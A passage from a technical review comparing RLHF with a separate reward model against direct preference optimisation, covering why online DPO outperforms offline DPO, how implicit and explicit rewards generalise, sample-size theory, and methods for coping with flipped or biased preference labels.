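2. Reinforcement learning looks for the policy closest to the distribution proportional to $\exp(\hat r)$.
3. Since $\hat r$ is already the log-probability of an available policy, reinforcement learning returns that policy, which is the one the direct method had found.

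Rafailov and colleagues' equivalence proof assumes that the policy can represent any distribution. This theorem also covers limited networks, provided that the reward model has the same limits as the policy. It holds for any number of preference pairs, however narrow the range of responses they cover. However, it leaves out the reference model and replaces the KL penalty with a bonus for varied output. A companion theorem includes the reference model, but it also assumes that the policy network can represent the exact optimum of the DPO loss.

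Real setups seem close to meeting these conditions, because a reward model is normally the same network as the policy with its last layer replaced. Both theorems also assume that training finds the exact optimum, which real training doesn't.

### A gap that survives the controls

To find out which assumption fails, Swamy and colleagues trained Pythia models with 1.4, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts, using about 93,000 preference pairs. The reward model and the DPO policy started from the same fine-tuned checkpoint and were trained on the same pairs. The researchers compared offline and online DPO rather than using PPO, because a different optimiser could have changed the results. Offline DPO used the original pairs. For online DPO, they sampled 25 summaries of each post from the policy, ranked them with the reward model, and paired the highest-ranked summary with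 the lowest-ranked. This was only a limited form of online training, because they sampled once, before training began. All other settings were the same.

With GPT-4o as judge, online DPO had a win rate 10 to 12 percentage points above offline DPO's after the same number of training steps. The researchers had tuned offline DPO carefully, and its scores were well above those in earlier papers. Running online DPO on a finished DPO policy improved the policy further without new human labels. The extra round also improved the policy's value on the original training objective, which combines fit to the preference pairs with the KL penalty, so bias in GPT-4o's judgments doesn't fully account for the gain.

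### Explanations that fall short

One existing explanation is that offline DPO's KL penalty measures the policy's drift only on responses in the dataset, so the dataset needs to cover most of what the policy might generate. Swamy and colleagues accept that this contributes to the gap. But both of their runs used the same penalty, and in earlier work DPO still trailed online methods even with an added KL term computed on fresh samples.

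One experiment counts against another possible explanation, that fresh samples make the optimum easier to find even though they carry no new information, just as extra digits make a Sudoku easier when the original clues already determine the answer. If this were right, more samples should help more, but when Swamy and colleagues nearly tripled the number of training examples by adding prompts from the fine-tuning data, the win rate barely changed.

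They also tested whether reward models benefit more than policies from varied data. They built a deliberately narrow dataset, in which the fine-tuned model wrote both summaries in every pair and GPT-4o picked the winner. Online DPO still improved a policy already trained with DPO, but when it started from the fine-tuned model, it did only about as well as offline DPO.

Swamy and colleagues find this unsurprising, since online DPO was then just relabelling similar samples with an imitation of GPT-4o's judgement, but the result still deserves attention.

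When the fixed pairs already come from the policy's own distribution, most of the first-round advantage seems to disappear, so part of the original 10 to 12 points probably came from training on responses the policy would actually produce. GPT-4o was both labeller and judge in this run, which may have favoured offline DPO.

The remaining explanation is that reward models generalise better to responses unlike their training data. Lin and colleagues had found this when they compared a standard reward model with DPO's implicit reward in *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model Induced by Direct Preference Optimization* (2024). But DPO's score differs from a standard reward model's in two ways. It sums the policy's token log-probabilities, and it subtracts the reference model's. Swamy and colleagues separated these differences by training a third scorer, which used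 the policy's log-probabilities without a reference model.

The reward model ranked held-out pairs from the same dataset best, followed by the scorer without a reference model and then DPO's implicit reward. The order was the same when each scorer picked the best of a large number of fresh summaries. Since the implicit reward is worse even on familiar kinds of response, weak generalisation to unfamiliar ones can't be the root cause.

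### Is judging simpler than writing?

Swamy and colleagues propose that the gap arises in tasks where judging a response well takes a simpler function than writing a good one. For example, it is easier to notice that a summary omits a post's main point than to write one that includes it. If neural networks need fewer examples to learn simpler functions, the reward model will learn a fairly simple rule that fits the pairs. Reinforcement learning then searches only the policies that are optimal for some simple rule, while DPO searches all policies. On this account, the reward model helps by narrowing the search and needs no extra information to do so.

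It may seem odd that one function is simpler than the other when the DPO derivation converts each into the other. The conversion is much harder in one direction. Going from a policy to its implicit reward takes only a logarithm, but going from a reward to its best policy means solving a reinforcement-learning problem. Shi, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning*, write out what the policy has to learn. For each opening $y_{\le t}$ of a response, it must represent the value

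$$q(x, y_{\le t}) = \beta \log \mathbb{E}_{\text{ref}}\big[\exp(r(x,y)/\beta)\big]$$

where the average is over the ways in which the reference model might finish the response.

Suppose a response gets a reward of 2 if it ends correctly and 0 if it doesn't, and let $\beta = 1$. If the reference model would finish correctly half the time after a certain opening, that opening has a value of $\ln(0.5e^2 + 0.5) = 1.43$. If it would finish correctly only a tenth of the time, the value is 0.49. The reward model only has to learn which endings are correct, while the policy needs a value for every opening. Those values depend on how the reference model tends to continue as well as on what people prefer.

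Swamy and colleagues found that, in best-of-N sampling, a reward model much smaller than the policy picked summaries about as well as one of the same size, and a much larger one did no better. This suggests that judging summaries doesn't take much capacity. They then designed two tasks in which judging should be no simpler than writing, and predicted that online DPO would lose its advantage on them.

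- When the models wrote two-word summaries, online DPO improved the offline DPO policy's win rate by only about 1 point.
- When the reward was ROUGE-L, which measures how many words a summary shares, in order, with a human-written one, online DPO brought no improvement. To judge by this metric a model must effectively know the human summary, and then it could simply write it out.

Both predictions came true, but other explanations fit them too. The researchers sampled at a temperature of 0.1, which makes a model choose its most probable tokens nearly every time. Few of the 25 two-word summaries of the same post may have been distinct, leaving little difference between the best and the worst. A reward model would probably struggle to learn ROUGE-L from pairs, and poor labels would not help a policy, whatever normally causes the gap. An additional pass of offline DPO did raise the ROUGE-L score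 slightly, so the policy could still improve. Swamy and colleagues claim only that they found less evidence against this hypothesis than against the others.

### Ranking well without being able to write

Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025) show in *Why Is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* that a model can rank responses well even if it can't write good ones. This counts against the explanation that DPO's implicit reward ranks badly because the model must also learn to write good responses.

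The proof relies on the fact that the implicit reward measures how much a response's probability has changed relative to the reference model. Suppose a new model is made by multiplying the reference model's probability of every correct response by $e^{\delta/\beta}$, then rescaling all the probabilities so that they sum to 1. The rescaling affects every response to a prompt equally, so each correct response has an implicit reward exactly $\delta$ above each incorrect one, and the new model ranks them perfectly. But the total probability of a correct response grows by a factor of at most $e^{\delta/\beta}$. With $\beta = 0.1$ and a margin of $\delta = 0.5$, that factor is $e^5$, or about 148. If the reference model writes a correct response once in a trillion attempts, the new model does so at most about 148 times in a trillion.

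Razin and colleagues tested this on Hamiltonian cycles, which are routes through a graph that visit every point exactly once and return to the start. Checking a proposed route is easy, but finding one is believed to be hard in general. They trained Pythia-1B on pairs in which the chosen response was a valid cycle and the rejected one was not. On new graphs, the implicit reward ranked 99.3% of pairs correctly and the separate reward model ranked 98.0% correctly. The model behind the implicit reward generated no valid cycles, even for graphs it had trained on.

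This is strong evidence against one version of the judging-and-writing explanation, because a model doesn't need to learn to write good responses for its implicit reward to rank them. The result doesn't explain policy quality, which was the main concern of Swamy and colleagues. A policy can rank Hamiltonian cycles almost perfectly and still be unable to produce one. Razin and colleagues accept that the difficulty of generating good responses may contribute to the difference between policies trained with DPO and with RLHF.

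### The implicit reward's sensitivity to wording

Razin and colleagues trace the ranking gap to how each kind of score changes during training. They first simplify by freezing the network's internal features and training only the last layer. One update on a preference pair then raises the reward model's score for an unseen response if its features are more similar to those of the chosen response than to those of the rejected one, and lowers it if the reverse is true. These features tend to capture meaning, so a response that says the same thing as the chosen one in different words should also score higher.

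The implicit reward behaves differently from a separate reward model because it is computed from token probabilities, which must sum to one at each position. If the chosen response begins with "Yes", training raises the probability of "Yes" at that position, partly by lowering the probability of alternatives such as "Sure". An update that should favour agreement can therefore lower the score of a response that agrees in other words. The effect is strongest when each token would be likely in the other's place.

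Razin and colleagues prove that, when responses are a single token and the features are frozen, the implicit reward never exceeds 50% accuracy on pairs of tokens absent from the training responses. A separate reward model can rank such pairs correctly if the features separate good responses from bad ones.

The researchers then trained the whole network in a small experiment with four language models. The prompts asked whether the model agreed with a statement. The researchers wrote four responses that agreed and four that disagreed, and always labeled the agreeing ones as preferred. The separate reward model and the implicit reward both ranked these original responses perfectly. On paraphrases, the separate reward model was still perfect, but the implicit reward was right only about 2% of the time. Random guessing would have scored 50%, so training had led the implicit reward to be higher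 for the wrong paraphrases.

A test with eight fixed responses is extreme. A more realistic test used six instruction-tuned models with 1 to 8 billion parameters, trained on either UltraFeedback or RewardMATH, a dataset of correct and incorrect maths solutions.

| Training data | Test data | Reward model accuracy | Implicit reward accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback | Held-out UltraFeedback pairs | 75.2% | 64.6% |
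| UltraFeedback | The same pairs, paraphrased or translated | 66.5% | 60.2% |
| UltraFeedback | Maths and code | 62.1% | 72.0% |
| RewardMATH | Held-out RewardMATH pairs | 97.1% | 97.2% |
| RewardMATH | Maths pairs from RewardBench | 98.8% | 51.5% |
| RewardMATH | General chat and code | 50.5% | 51.7% |

The separate reward model did better whenever the subject stayed the same and the wording changed. Razin and colleagues think this also explains its 10.6-point lead on ordinary held-out pairs, since new responses to similar prompts use different words. The explanation is plausible, but they proposed it after seeing the result.

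When the subject changed to maths and code, the implicit reward was almost 10 points more accurate than the separate reward model after training on UltraFeedback. Razin and colleagues don't explain this exception to the usual claim that reward models generalise better. The approximate tie in the last row means much less, because both scores were close to random guessing.

The gap remained after removing the reference model from the implicit reward, and also after training the reward model on features from every token instead of only the final one. The first result fits Swamy and colleagues' finding that a scorer without a reference model still ranked responses worse than a reward model did. The reference model may widen the gap, but it isn't the main cause.

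Reward models also gave a wider spread of scores. After adjusting for scale, the average score difference between two held-out UltraFeedback responses was 1.01 for the reward model and 0.81 for the implicit reward. Scores that are too close together give reinforcement learning a weak signal, so a wider spread is a separate advantage when the scores are used to train a policy. But better ranking doesn't guarantee a better policy, since Ivison and colleagues found that their most accurate reward model produced the worst policy.

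### When one of the models is too limited

The explanations so far concern models that can represent the right answer. Shi and colleagues study models that can't, assuming unlimited preference data and perfect optimisation. They judge each policy by its average true reward minus its KL penalty.

| Can the reward model represent the true reward? | Can the policy represent the optimum? | Result |
|---|---|---|
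| Yes | Yes | RLHF and DPO both reach the optimum |
| Yes | No | RLHF finds the best available policy; DPO can do worse |
| No | Yes | DPO reaches the optimum; RLHF can do worse |
| No | No | Either can win |

When the policy is too limited but the reward model isn't, RLHF learns the true reward and then searches for the available policy that earns the most reward. DPO searches for the available policy whose probabilities best reproduce people's choices, which can be a different policy. Online DPO doesn't always fix this, even with a sampling scheme designed to make its objective resemble RLHF's.

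DPO does better when the reward model is too limited but the policy model is not. RLHF then optimises the policy against a distorted reward, whereas DPO fits the policy to the preferences directly. Nika, Mandal and colleagues had found a similar result for linear rewards in *Reward Model Learning vs. Direct Policy Optimization* (2024). If the best linear reward differs from the true one by up to $\epsilon$, their guarantee for RLHF includes an error of $2\epsilon$ that no amount of data removes. For DPO, lowering $\beta$ as the dataset grows can shrink the corresponding error if the best available policy is close enough to the true optimum.

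When the reward model and the policy are both too limited, RLHF and DPO still perform equally well if the two models can represent the same rewards, up to a constant for each prompt. Online DPO can then outperform both methods because it learns from pairs that reflect the current policy's outputs.

Shi and colleagues tested these cases with GPT-2-large, which has 774 million parameters, treating an existing harmlessness scorer as the true reward. They limited the policy by freezing the first half of its layers, and the reward model by training only its last block and output layer. RLHF did better than online DPO when only the policy was limited, and worse when only the reward model was limited or when both were. Shi and colleagues attribute the result with both limited to their reward model being especially weak. These runs didn't include offline DPO, so they don't directly test the predictions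 for it.

It is hard to tell which case applies to a real model. InstructGPT's reward model was far smaller than its largest policy, which might suggest that the reward model was the weaker of the two. But small reward models judged summaries well in Swamy and colleagues' tests, and the values a policy must learn are more complicated than the reward. Shi and colleagues think the policy is more likely to fall short when the two models are the same size.

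They also cite Rafailov and colleagues' film-review experiment as a case where DPO did better because the reward model was weak, but a weak reward model can't fully explain the result.

### How many preference pairs each method needs

With limited data, a model can perform poorly because it has seen too few preference pairs. Nika and colleagues calculated how quickly each method improves with more data when rewards are linear in $d_R$ features and log policy probabilities are linear in $d_P$ features, up to a normalising constant. With $n$ pairs, and ignoring a term from the KL penalty, RLHF's loss of reward is of order $\sqrt{d_R/n}$ and DPO's is of order $d_P/(\beta n)$.

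With 1,000 features each for the reward and the policy, $\beta = 0.1$, and constants ignored, the expressions give 0.32 for RLHF and 1.0 for DPO at 10,000 pairs. They are equal at 100,000 pairs, and at a million pairs DPO is ahead, with 0.01 against 0.032 for RLHF. However, a developer can choose $\beta$ to suit the dataset. With the best choice, DPO's rate becomes $\sqrt{d_P/n}$, which differs from RLHF's only in the number of features. In this analysis, RLHF has a lasting statistical advantage only if the reward needs fewer features than the policy.

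Shi and colleagues show how a separate reward model could have an advantage even when both methods train on the same number of comparisons, $n$. They consider two-token responses in which the first token has $d$ features but only $k$ of them affect the reward. A reward model can exploit this sparsity, but DPO can't because the value of the first token also depends on how the reference model would continue, which can involve all $d$ features. The average squared error in reward differences is then of order $k \log d / n$ for the reward model and $d/n$ for DPO.

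With $d = 1000$ and $k = 50$, the values to compare are 1,000 for DPO and $50 \times \ln 1000 \approx 345$ for the reward model. DPO's error is therefore about 2.9 times as large at the same number of pairs, again ignoring constants. Assuming that 5% of features matter is reasonable because Shi and colleagues cite a measurement of 4.2% to 7.5% for reward models trained on frozen features. If more than about 14% mattered, the reward model's advantage in this example would disappear.

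The reward model's rate also depends on an estimator that limits how many features it may use. In the example, an exhaustive search would have to consider about $10^{85}$ sets of 50 features. Shi and colleagues give a practical alternative that penalises the total size of the weights, but its guarantee is only of order $\sqrt{k \log d / n}$. Their proof that DPO can't beat $d/n$ applies only once $n$ is of order $d^2$, or about a million pairs here. At that size, the practical estimator's guarantee is 0.019 and DPO's rate is 0.001, so the theorem doesn't establish that the practical estimator beats DPO, though that estimator may do better than its guarantee. Ordinary reward-model training uses neither estimator. Razin and colleagues make the related criticism that the result needs unusual models and an estimation method tailored to one particular reward.

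In their ranking experiments, Shi and colleagues used ordinary training to fit GPT-2-large on 1,000 to 9,000 pairs from a safety dataset, once with labels for the better response and once with labels for the safer one. Every model reached at least 85% accuracy on its training pairs. As the number of pairs fell, the separate reward model ranked responses better than DPO's implicit reward on both tasks. This supports the claim that reward models need less data, but it doesn't show that sparsity is the reason, since sensitivity to wording could have the same effect. Swamy and colleagues measured policy quality instead of ranking accuracy and found that the gap stayed roughly constant as they reduced the number of pairs.

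Neither the experiments nor the theorems determine whether a separate reward model's advantage would grow or shrink in larger models. The largest model in the experiments had 8 billion parameters, and the theorems about sample size treat a model's features as fixed, whereas real training changes them. A larger model might learn features that make the true reward simpler, which would help the reward model, or it might have enough capacity that the policy's harder task no longer matters.

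## Does noisy preference data favour a reward model?

Noisy labels alone are not a good reason to choose a reward model. Reward models and DPO minimise the same loss on the same labels, and with enough data random errors distort both in the same way. This weakens the common argument that a reward model smooths out labelling errors before they reach the policy. A reward model can help when data is limited, because a developer can stop its training early, average several reward models, or check the scores before training a policy on them. But DPO outperformed PPO in the closest thing to a direct test, a small task with 40% of the labels flipped.

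### How many labels are wrong?

*Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II* (Wang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) cites two measurements of annotator agreement. Anthropic's researchers agreed with their crowd workers on about 63% of comparisons, and OpenAI's training labellers agreed with one another on 72.6%, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

The flip rate, $\varepsilon$, is the fraction of labels that are wrong. Suppose every pair has a right answer and each annotator independently misses it with probability $\varepsilon$. Two annotators then agree with probability $(1-\varepsilon)^2 + \varepsilon^2$, so 72.6% agreement implies a flip rate of about 16%, and 63% implies about 25%. The 63% is agreement between Anthropic's researchers and its crowd workers, so if the researchers were always right, the crowd workers were wrong 37% of the time.

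Annotators can also disagree without anyone making a mistake. If 80% of people prefer one response to another, two people picked at random will agree only 68% of the time ($0.8^2 + 0.2^2$). So agreement figures alone can't distinguish errors from differences in taste. The distinction matters because minority votes that reflect taste show how strong a preference is, and both methods need that information.

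In some preference pairs, neither response is clearly better. Wang and colleagues found a pair in HH-RLHF in which a user wants help with an outdoor running routine. One response asks what kind of running interests them and the other asks what kind of program they are looking for, but the dataset still labels one as preferred.

### Random flips with unlimited data

Suppose each label flips at random with probability $\varepsilon$, whatever the responses are. If people truly prefer the first response with probability $p$, the dataset will show them preferring it with probability

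$$\tilde p = (1-\varepsilon)\,p + \varepsilon\,(1-p)$$

With $p = 0.8$ and a 20% flip rate, $\tilde p$ is 0.68, and the log-odds fall from 1.386 to 0.754. A reward model's loss is lowest when the difference between its two scores equals the observed log-odds, so with unlimited data that difference converges to 0.754.

DPO's implicit rewards converge to the same difference. Qu, Li and Yuan (2026) derive this shift for DPO in *Metadata-Free Meta-Reweighted Direct Preference Optimization Under Noisy Preference Labels* and observe that reward modelling estimates the same preference probabilities. With $\beta = 0.1$, the gap between the two log ratios shrinks from 13.86 nats to 7.54 under either method.

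As long as fewer than half the labels flip, the better response is still preferred more often. But flips shrink strong preferences proportionally more than weak ones. At a 20% flip rate, a 60% preference loses about 40% of its log-odds, while a 99% preference loses 71%. At that rate, the observed log-odds can't exceed 1.386, however strong the true preference is, because at least 20% of the labels favour the other response.

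This uneven compression also breaks the Bradley-Terry assumption. Suppose people prefer A to B 80% of the time, and B to C 80% of the time. Under Bradley-Terry, they prefer A to C 94.1% of the time. After 20% of the labels are flipped, the observed log-odds are 0.754, 0.754 and 1.179, but on a single reward scale the last would have to be the sum of the first two, 1.508. Neither a reward model nor an implicit reward can match all three numbers.

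So with unlimited data, a reward model has no smoothing advantage. Any smoothing advantage must come from how the model handles a limited number of labels.

### One label per pair

Most preference datasets have one label for each pair of responses. Taken alone, that label pushes the gap between the two responses' scores towards infinity, in the wrong direction if the label is wrong. This is as true of a reward model as of a direct method. The gap stays finite only because other pairs also affect the scores or because training ends.

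Once the model has learned the true order, a wrong label also affects the gradient more than a right one. Suppose the model already scores the better response 3 points higher. In DPO's gradient, a correct label on this pair has a weight of $\sigma(-3) = 0.047$, and a flipped label has a weight of $\sigma(3) = 0.953$, about 20 times as much. If 20% of labels are flipped, the wrong labels outweigh the right ones at this gap, and the average update narrows it. The reward model's gradient uses the same weights.

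DPO training on a mislabelled pair directly changes the policy's probabilities for the two responses. With a reward model, the mislabelled pair changes the scores for those responses, which affects the policy only if it generates responses whose scores have changed.

Mislabelled data may also affect a reward model less than a direct method. Razin and colleagues found that what a reward model learns from one response carries over to others with the same meaning, whereas the implicit reward in direct methods depends more on exact wording. If a mislabelled response is similar in meaning to twenty correctly labelled ones, a reward model should therefore be more likely to rank it correctly. This is an extrapolation, because their experiments didn't vary the flip rate.

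A separate reward model also lets the developer control label fitting and policy training separately. Stopping DPO early limits how much it overfits the labels, but it also limits how far the policy improves. With a reward model, the developer can stop fitting the labels after one pass and still train the policy for as long as it keeps improving. The developer can also score outputs with several reward models while deploying only one policy, and can discard a reward model that does badly on trusted held-out pairs before it affects the policy.

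This protection is not automatic, because reward models can overfit too. InstructGPT's reward model at first overfitted within a single pass over its data. When Wang and colleagues trained a reward model on only the tenth of HH-RLHF with the clearest preferences, the training loss quickly dropped to almost zero while the validation loss rose, which they attribute to the model learning surface patterns. A large reward model trained for several passes over its data can memorise flipped labels just as DPO can, and PPO will then train the policy on those errors.

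### Correcting the loss for random flips

If a developer knows the flip rate, or can guess it, a small change to the loss can account for it. Let $\mathcal{L}$ be the DPO loss for a pair as labelled, and $\mathcal{L}'$ the loss for the same pair with the label reversed. Conservative DPO (cDPO), which Mitchell proposed in 2023, uses label smoothing:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{cDPO}} = (1-\varepsilon)\,\mathcal{L} + \varepsilon\,\mathcal{L}'$$

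Robust DPO (rDPO), from Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, subtracts the reversed loss instead:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{rDPO}} = \frac{(1-\varepsilon)\,\mathcal{L} - \varepsilon\,\mathcal{L}'}{1-2\varepsilon}$$

At a 20% flip rate, rDPO weights the loss for the observed label by 1.33 and the loss for the opposite label by −0.33. The negative weight makes the errors cancel. The observed label is correct 80% of the time and flipped 20% of the time, so the correct label's loss has an average weight of $0.8 \times 1.33 + 0.2 \times (-0.33) = 1$. The incorrect label's loss has an average weight of $0.8 \times (-0.33) + 0.2 \times 1.33 = 0$. On average, then, rDPO minimises the same loss that clean labels would have given.

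The two corrections behave very differently. The table compares them on the earlier example, a true preference of 0.8 with 20% flips, for which the correct gap is 1.386.

| Loss | Weights on $\mathcal{L}$ and $\mathcal{L}'$ | Gap that minimises the loss on one label | Gap with unlimited noisy labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 1 and 0 | Infinite | 0.754 |
| cDPO | 0.8 and 0.2 | 1.386 | 0.439 |
| rDPO | 1.33 and −0.33 | Infinite | 1.386 |

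Smoothing limits the damage any single label can do, because it gives every pair a finite target. But it adds to the shrinkage that flips cause instead of undoing it. Only rDPO recovers the right answer on average, and it does so by giving every pair more weight. At a 20% flip rate, its gradient weight is always 0.33 higher than DPO's, so a flipped label keeps pushing the model in the wrong direction however wide the gap becomes. Chowdhury and colleagues' error bound reflects this sensitivity to flipped labels. It implies that rDPO needs $1/(1-2\varepsilon)^2$ times as many pairs as DPO would need with clean labels, or 2.8 times at 20% flips and 25 times at 40%.

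Both corrections can also be used to train a reward model. Wang and colleagues trained reward models with the smoothed version, and Chowdhury and colleagues trained them with both.

Nobody knows the true flip rate in real preference data. Chowdhury and colleagues tried assumed rates from 10% to 40% on HH-RLHF, and 10% gave the best results. At that rate, with Llama 2 7B, rDPO improved on the supervised model's win rate by 51.2%, compared with 45.8% for DPO and 39.2% for cDPO. The best assumed rate was well below the 25% or more that Anthropic's agreement figure would suggest, which fits the idea that much of the disagreement was not error. Chowdhury and colleagues didn't test rates between 0 and 10%, so the best rate could be lower still.

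### The same flips for DPO and PPO

Chowdhury and colleagues also trained DPO and PPO on the same flipped labels. They used a film-review task like the one in the original DPO paper, with a sentiment classifier as the true reward. After dropping pairs with nearly equal scores, they had 10,000 training pairs and flipped 40% of the labels at random. They trained DPO for 1,000 steps. For PPO, they trained a reward model for 1,000 steps and then made one pass through the training data. The figures below are average true rewards.

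| Labels and loss | DPO | PPO |
|---|---|---|
| Clean labels | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| 40% flipped, ordinary loss | 0.88 | 0.78 |
| 40% flipped, smoothed loss | 0.83 | 0.87 |
| 40% flipped, rDPO-style loss | 0.99 | 0.94 |

PPO lost about twice as much as DPO from the flipped labels. It should have lost less if reward models smoothed noise in any strong sense.

I would not lean heavily on this, however tempting the table is.

 

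DPO's score fell from 0.93 at step 200 to 0.72 at step 400, then stayed at 0.88 from step 600 onwards. If the researchers had stopped at step 400, PPO would have scored higher. They don't report how much scores varied between training runs, and they weren't trying to compare the two families, so they had no reason to tune them equally. A 40% flip rate is also higher than the agreement figures suggest for most real data.

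Smoothing made DPO worse and PPO better, and the arithmetic suggests why. The classifier always prefers the more positive review, so the true preference is 100%. With 40% of labels flipped, the DPO loss is lowest when the reward gap between the two responses is 0.405, and the cDPO loss is lowest at only 0.080. In DPO that gap determines how far the policy moves, so a cDPO policy stays very close to the reference model. A reward model with a gap of 0.080 still ranks the responses correctly, and PPO can make up for the small scale if it rescales its advantages, as Xu and colleagues' version does. If this explanation is right, a reward model has one advantage with noisy labels: the developer can fit it conservatively without also limiting how far the policy moves. A DPO user could try to get the same effect by lowering $\beta$.

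Later studies also found that smoothing hurts DPO. Qu and colleagues trained Llama 2 7B on summarisation and dialogue with 20% to 40% of labels flipped, and GPT-5.1 judged cDPO's responses worse than plain DPO's in all six tests. But these studies compare direct methods only with each other, so they can't show whether PPO would have done better.

### Errors that share a direction

Random flips are the mildest kind of label noise, because they don't favour any particular type of response. Suppose two responses are equally good but one is longer, and people would choose each half the time. Random flips leave the split at 50:50. But if hurried annotators reverse 20% of the judgements that the longer response should have won, and no others, it wins only 40% of the time, and its log-odds fall from 0 to −0.405. Collecting more labels from the same annotators makes the estimate more precise but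 doesn't remove this false preference for brevity.

Cho, Kim and Kim (2026), in *Learning Where It Matters*, tested both kinds of error on Pythia-2.8B, trained on HH-RLHF. They flipped labels either at random or to favour shorter responses. They compared DPO with Dr. DPO, which guards against worst-case noise, and with GAPO, their own method. They measured the percentage of test pairs that each model's reward ranked correctly.

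| Labels flipped | DPO, random | DPO, by length | Dr. DPO, random | Dr. DPO, by length | GAPO, random | GAPO, by length |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 63.3 | 63.3 | 66.2 | 66.2 | 66.8 | 66.8 |
| 10% | 62.3 | 51.7 | 65.4 | 62.1 | 65.6 | 63.3 |
| 20% | 62.9 | 54.3 | 64.2 | 49.2 | 64.9 | 58.3 |
| 30% | 58.5 | 54.3 | 62.7 | 48.3 | 62.8 | 56.6 |
| 40% | 57.0 | 52.0 | 58.8 | 44.9 | 59.8 | 52.0 |

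DPO lost one point when 10% of the preference labels were flipped at random, but 11.6 points when 10% were flipped based on length, which left it little better than guessing. The exact size of the second drop is doubtful, because DPO did better with 20% length-based flips than with 10%, and the results have no error bars. But length-based flips did more harm than random ones at every rate and for every method. Even Dr. DPO, which handled random flips well, fell below 50% with 20% length-based flips.

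A reward model would also learn a consistent labelling error. Generalising across similar responses reduces the effect of random errors, because correct labels outnumber them, but it spreads a consistent error to every response with the same feature. Averaging several reward models doesn't remove the error if they all learned from the same biased labels. Reinforcement learning then searches for high-scoring responses, so it will exploit a preference for brevity, including in responses much shorter than any in the dataset. DPO on fixed pairs also teaches the policy this bias, but it has no sampling step that would find more extreme examples.

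A reward model makes such a bias easier to find before it reaches the policy. The developer can shorten a set of responses without changing their content and see whether the scores rise.

### Using reward models to find bad labels

Wang and colleagues used reward models to clean the preference data. They trained ten on HH-RLHF, each with the pairs in a different order. For every pair, they averaged the ten differences between the chosen and rejected responses' scores, and called this average the preference strength. It was negative for about 25% of the training pairs, meaning that on average the models scored the rejected response higher, even after training on the pair. So the models had not simply memorised their data.

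To check whether those labels were wrong, the researchers had GPT-4 relabel a validation set. GPT-4 agreed with the original label for 16.4% of the 500 pairs with the lowest preference strength, 54.4% of pairs with a strength near zero, and 95.6% of the 500 pairs with the highest. GPT-4 and the reward models may share some biases, but such a strong pattern is hard to explain if most of the low-strength labels were right.

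They then divided the training data into ten groups by preference strength and trained a new reward model on each group alone.

| Preference strength | Effect on validation accuracy |
|---|---|
| Lowest 20% of pairs | Worse than guessing |
| Next 20% | About the same as guessing |
| Remaining 60% | Clearly better than guessing |

Reversing the labels of the lowest 20% of pairs made those pairs useful for training. Wang and colleagues recommend label smoothing for ambiguous pairs and add a margin to the loss so that stronger preferences get larger score differences. They report that reward models trained with these changes made reinforcement learning more stable and improved the final policy.

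This is good evidence that reward models can find bad labels, but it is weaker evidence for reward-model RLHF, because a developer can use the ten models to flag suspicious pairs, correct those pairs, and then run DPO on them. Wang and colleagues published HH-RLHF with its preference strengths, so a DPO user doesn't need to train the ten models for that dataset.

### Correcting labels within DPO

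Several methods from 2026 try to find bad labels using the DPO policy's own implicit rewards. The accuracy of any such method is limited because an unexpected label may be an honest minority vote. *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (Luo, Kesireddy and Vallepu, 2026) calculates this limit for a detector that already knows the true reward gap $d$ and sees one label. If the label is as likely to be flipped as not, the detector's error rate is at least $1/(1+e^{|d|})$, which is 4.7% at a gap of 3 and 27% at a gap of 1.

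The problem is just as clear at more realistic flip rates. Suppose 80% of people prefer the first response, 20% of labels are flipped, and the label favours the second. The label could be an unflipped minority vote (0.2 × 0.8) or a flipped majority vote (0.8 × 0.2). These are equally likely, so even with perfect knowledge of the true preference, a detector can do no better than chance on this label. Luo and colleagues show that finding every flipped label among $n$ pairs requires reward gaps of roughly $\log n$, which is about 10 for 20,000 pairs. This limit applies to both reward models and DPO.

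RW-DPO gives each preference pair a reliability weight between 0 and 1. A weight of 1 keeps the pair's label, 0.5 makes the pair uninformative, and 0 reverses the label. After an initial round of DPO, the method alternates between updating the weights and updating the policy. It lowers a pair's weight only when the policy ranks the rejected response clearly above the chosen one.

*PLC-DPO* (Cho, Ahn and Yun, 2026) instead treats each label as possibly correct, flipped or a tie. It compares a pair's implicit reward gap with the recent average to estimate how well each description fits, then weights three losses accordingly. One loss reinforces the label, one reverses it, and one discourages any large gap. Without added label flips, PLC-DPO won 60.5% of comparisons with plain DPO on average across 57 combinations of dataset, model and benchmark, while the next-best method won 55.5%.

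Luo and colleagues compared these methods on Qwen2.5-1.5B with 19,852 pairs from UltraFeedback. They used a reward model to judge each policy against one trained with DPO on the original labels, so a 50% win rate means the flipped labels did no net harm.

| Labels flipped | DPO | cDPO | rDPO | PLC-DPO | RW-DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 50.0% | – | – | 53.8% | 52.8% |
| 10% | 45.9% | 43.9% | 49.4% | 53.7% | 53.4% |
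| 20% | 41.7% | 36.6% | 46.6% | 54.2% | 53.7% |
| 30% | 34.5% | 29.9% | 40.0% | 54.0% | 55.1% |

DPO got progressively worse as more preference labels were flipped, while PLC-DPO and RW-DPO held steady. rDPO recovered only part of the lost performance, even though it was given the true flip rate.

PLC-DPO and RW-DPO mostly failed to find and repair the flipped labels. RW-DPO flagged about 30% of the flipped labels and 11% to 13% of the correct ones, and no more than half of its flags were right. PLC-DPO's corrections fell on flipped pairs no more often than they would by chance. Both methods also beat DPO when no labels had been flipped. UltraFeedback's own errors may account for some of that improvement, but the simpler explanation is that much of the benefit comes from limiting updates on pairs that the policy ranks against their labels, whether or not the labels are wrong.

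The other two methods give suspicious pairs less weight without reversing them. GAPO nudges the policy's weights in the direction that most reduces the average gap between chosen and rejected responses in a batch, then gives less weight to pairs whose gap shrinks a lot. When 20% of pairs were randomly flipped, flipped pairs made up 30.1% of the lowest-weighted fifth and 16.9% of the highest-weighted fifth. On Mistral-7B, the same flip rate still reduced GAPO's length-controlled AlpacaEval 2 score from 35.7 to 27.8, slightly above Dr. DPO's 27.4.

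Qu and colleagues' method, PACMR-DPO, trains a small network to weight each preference pair. To train it without clean labels, they translate prompts into Chinese and back, and reward weightings that keep the policy's preferences the same for both versions of a prompt. The weights separated good labels from bad ones in some settings but barely did so in others.

| Task and flip rate | Mean weight, correct labels | Mean weight, flipped labels | Wins against DPO |
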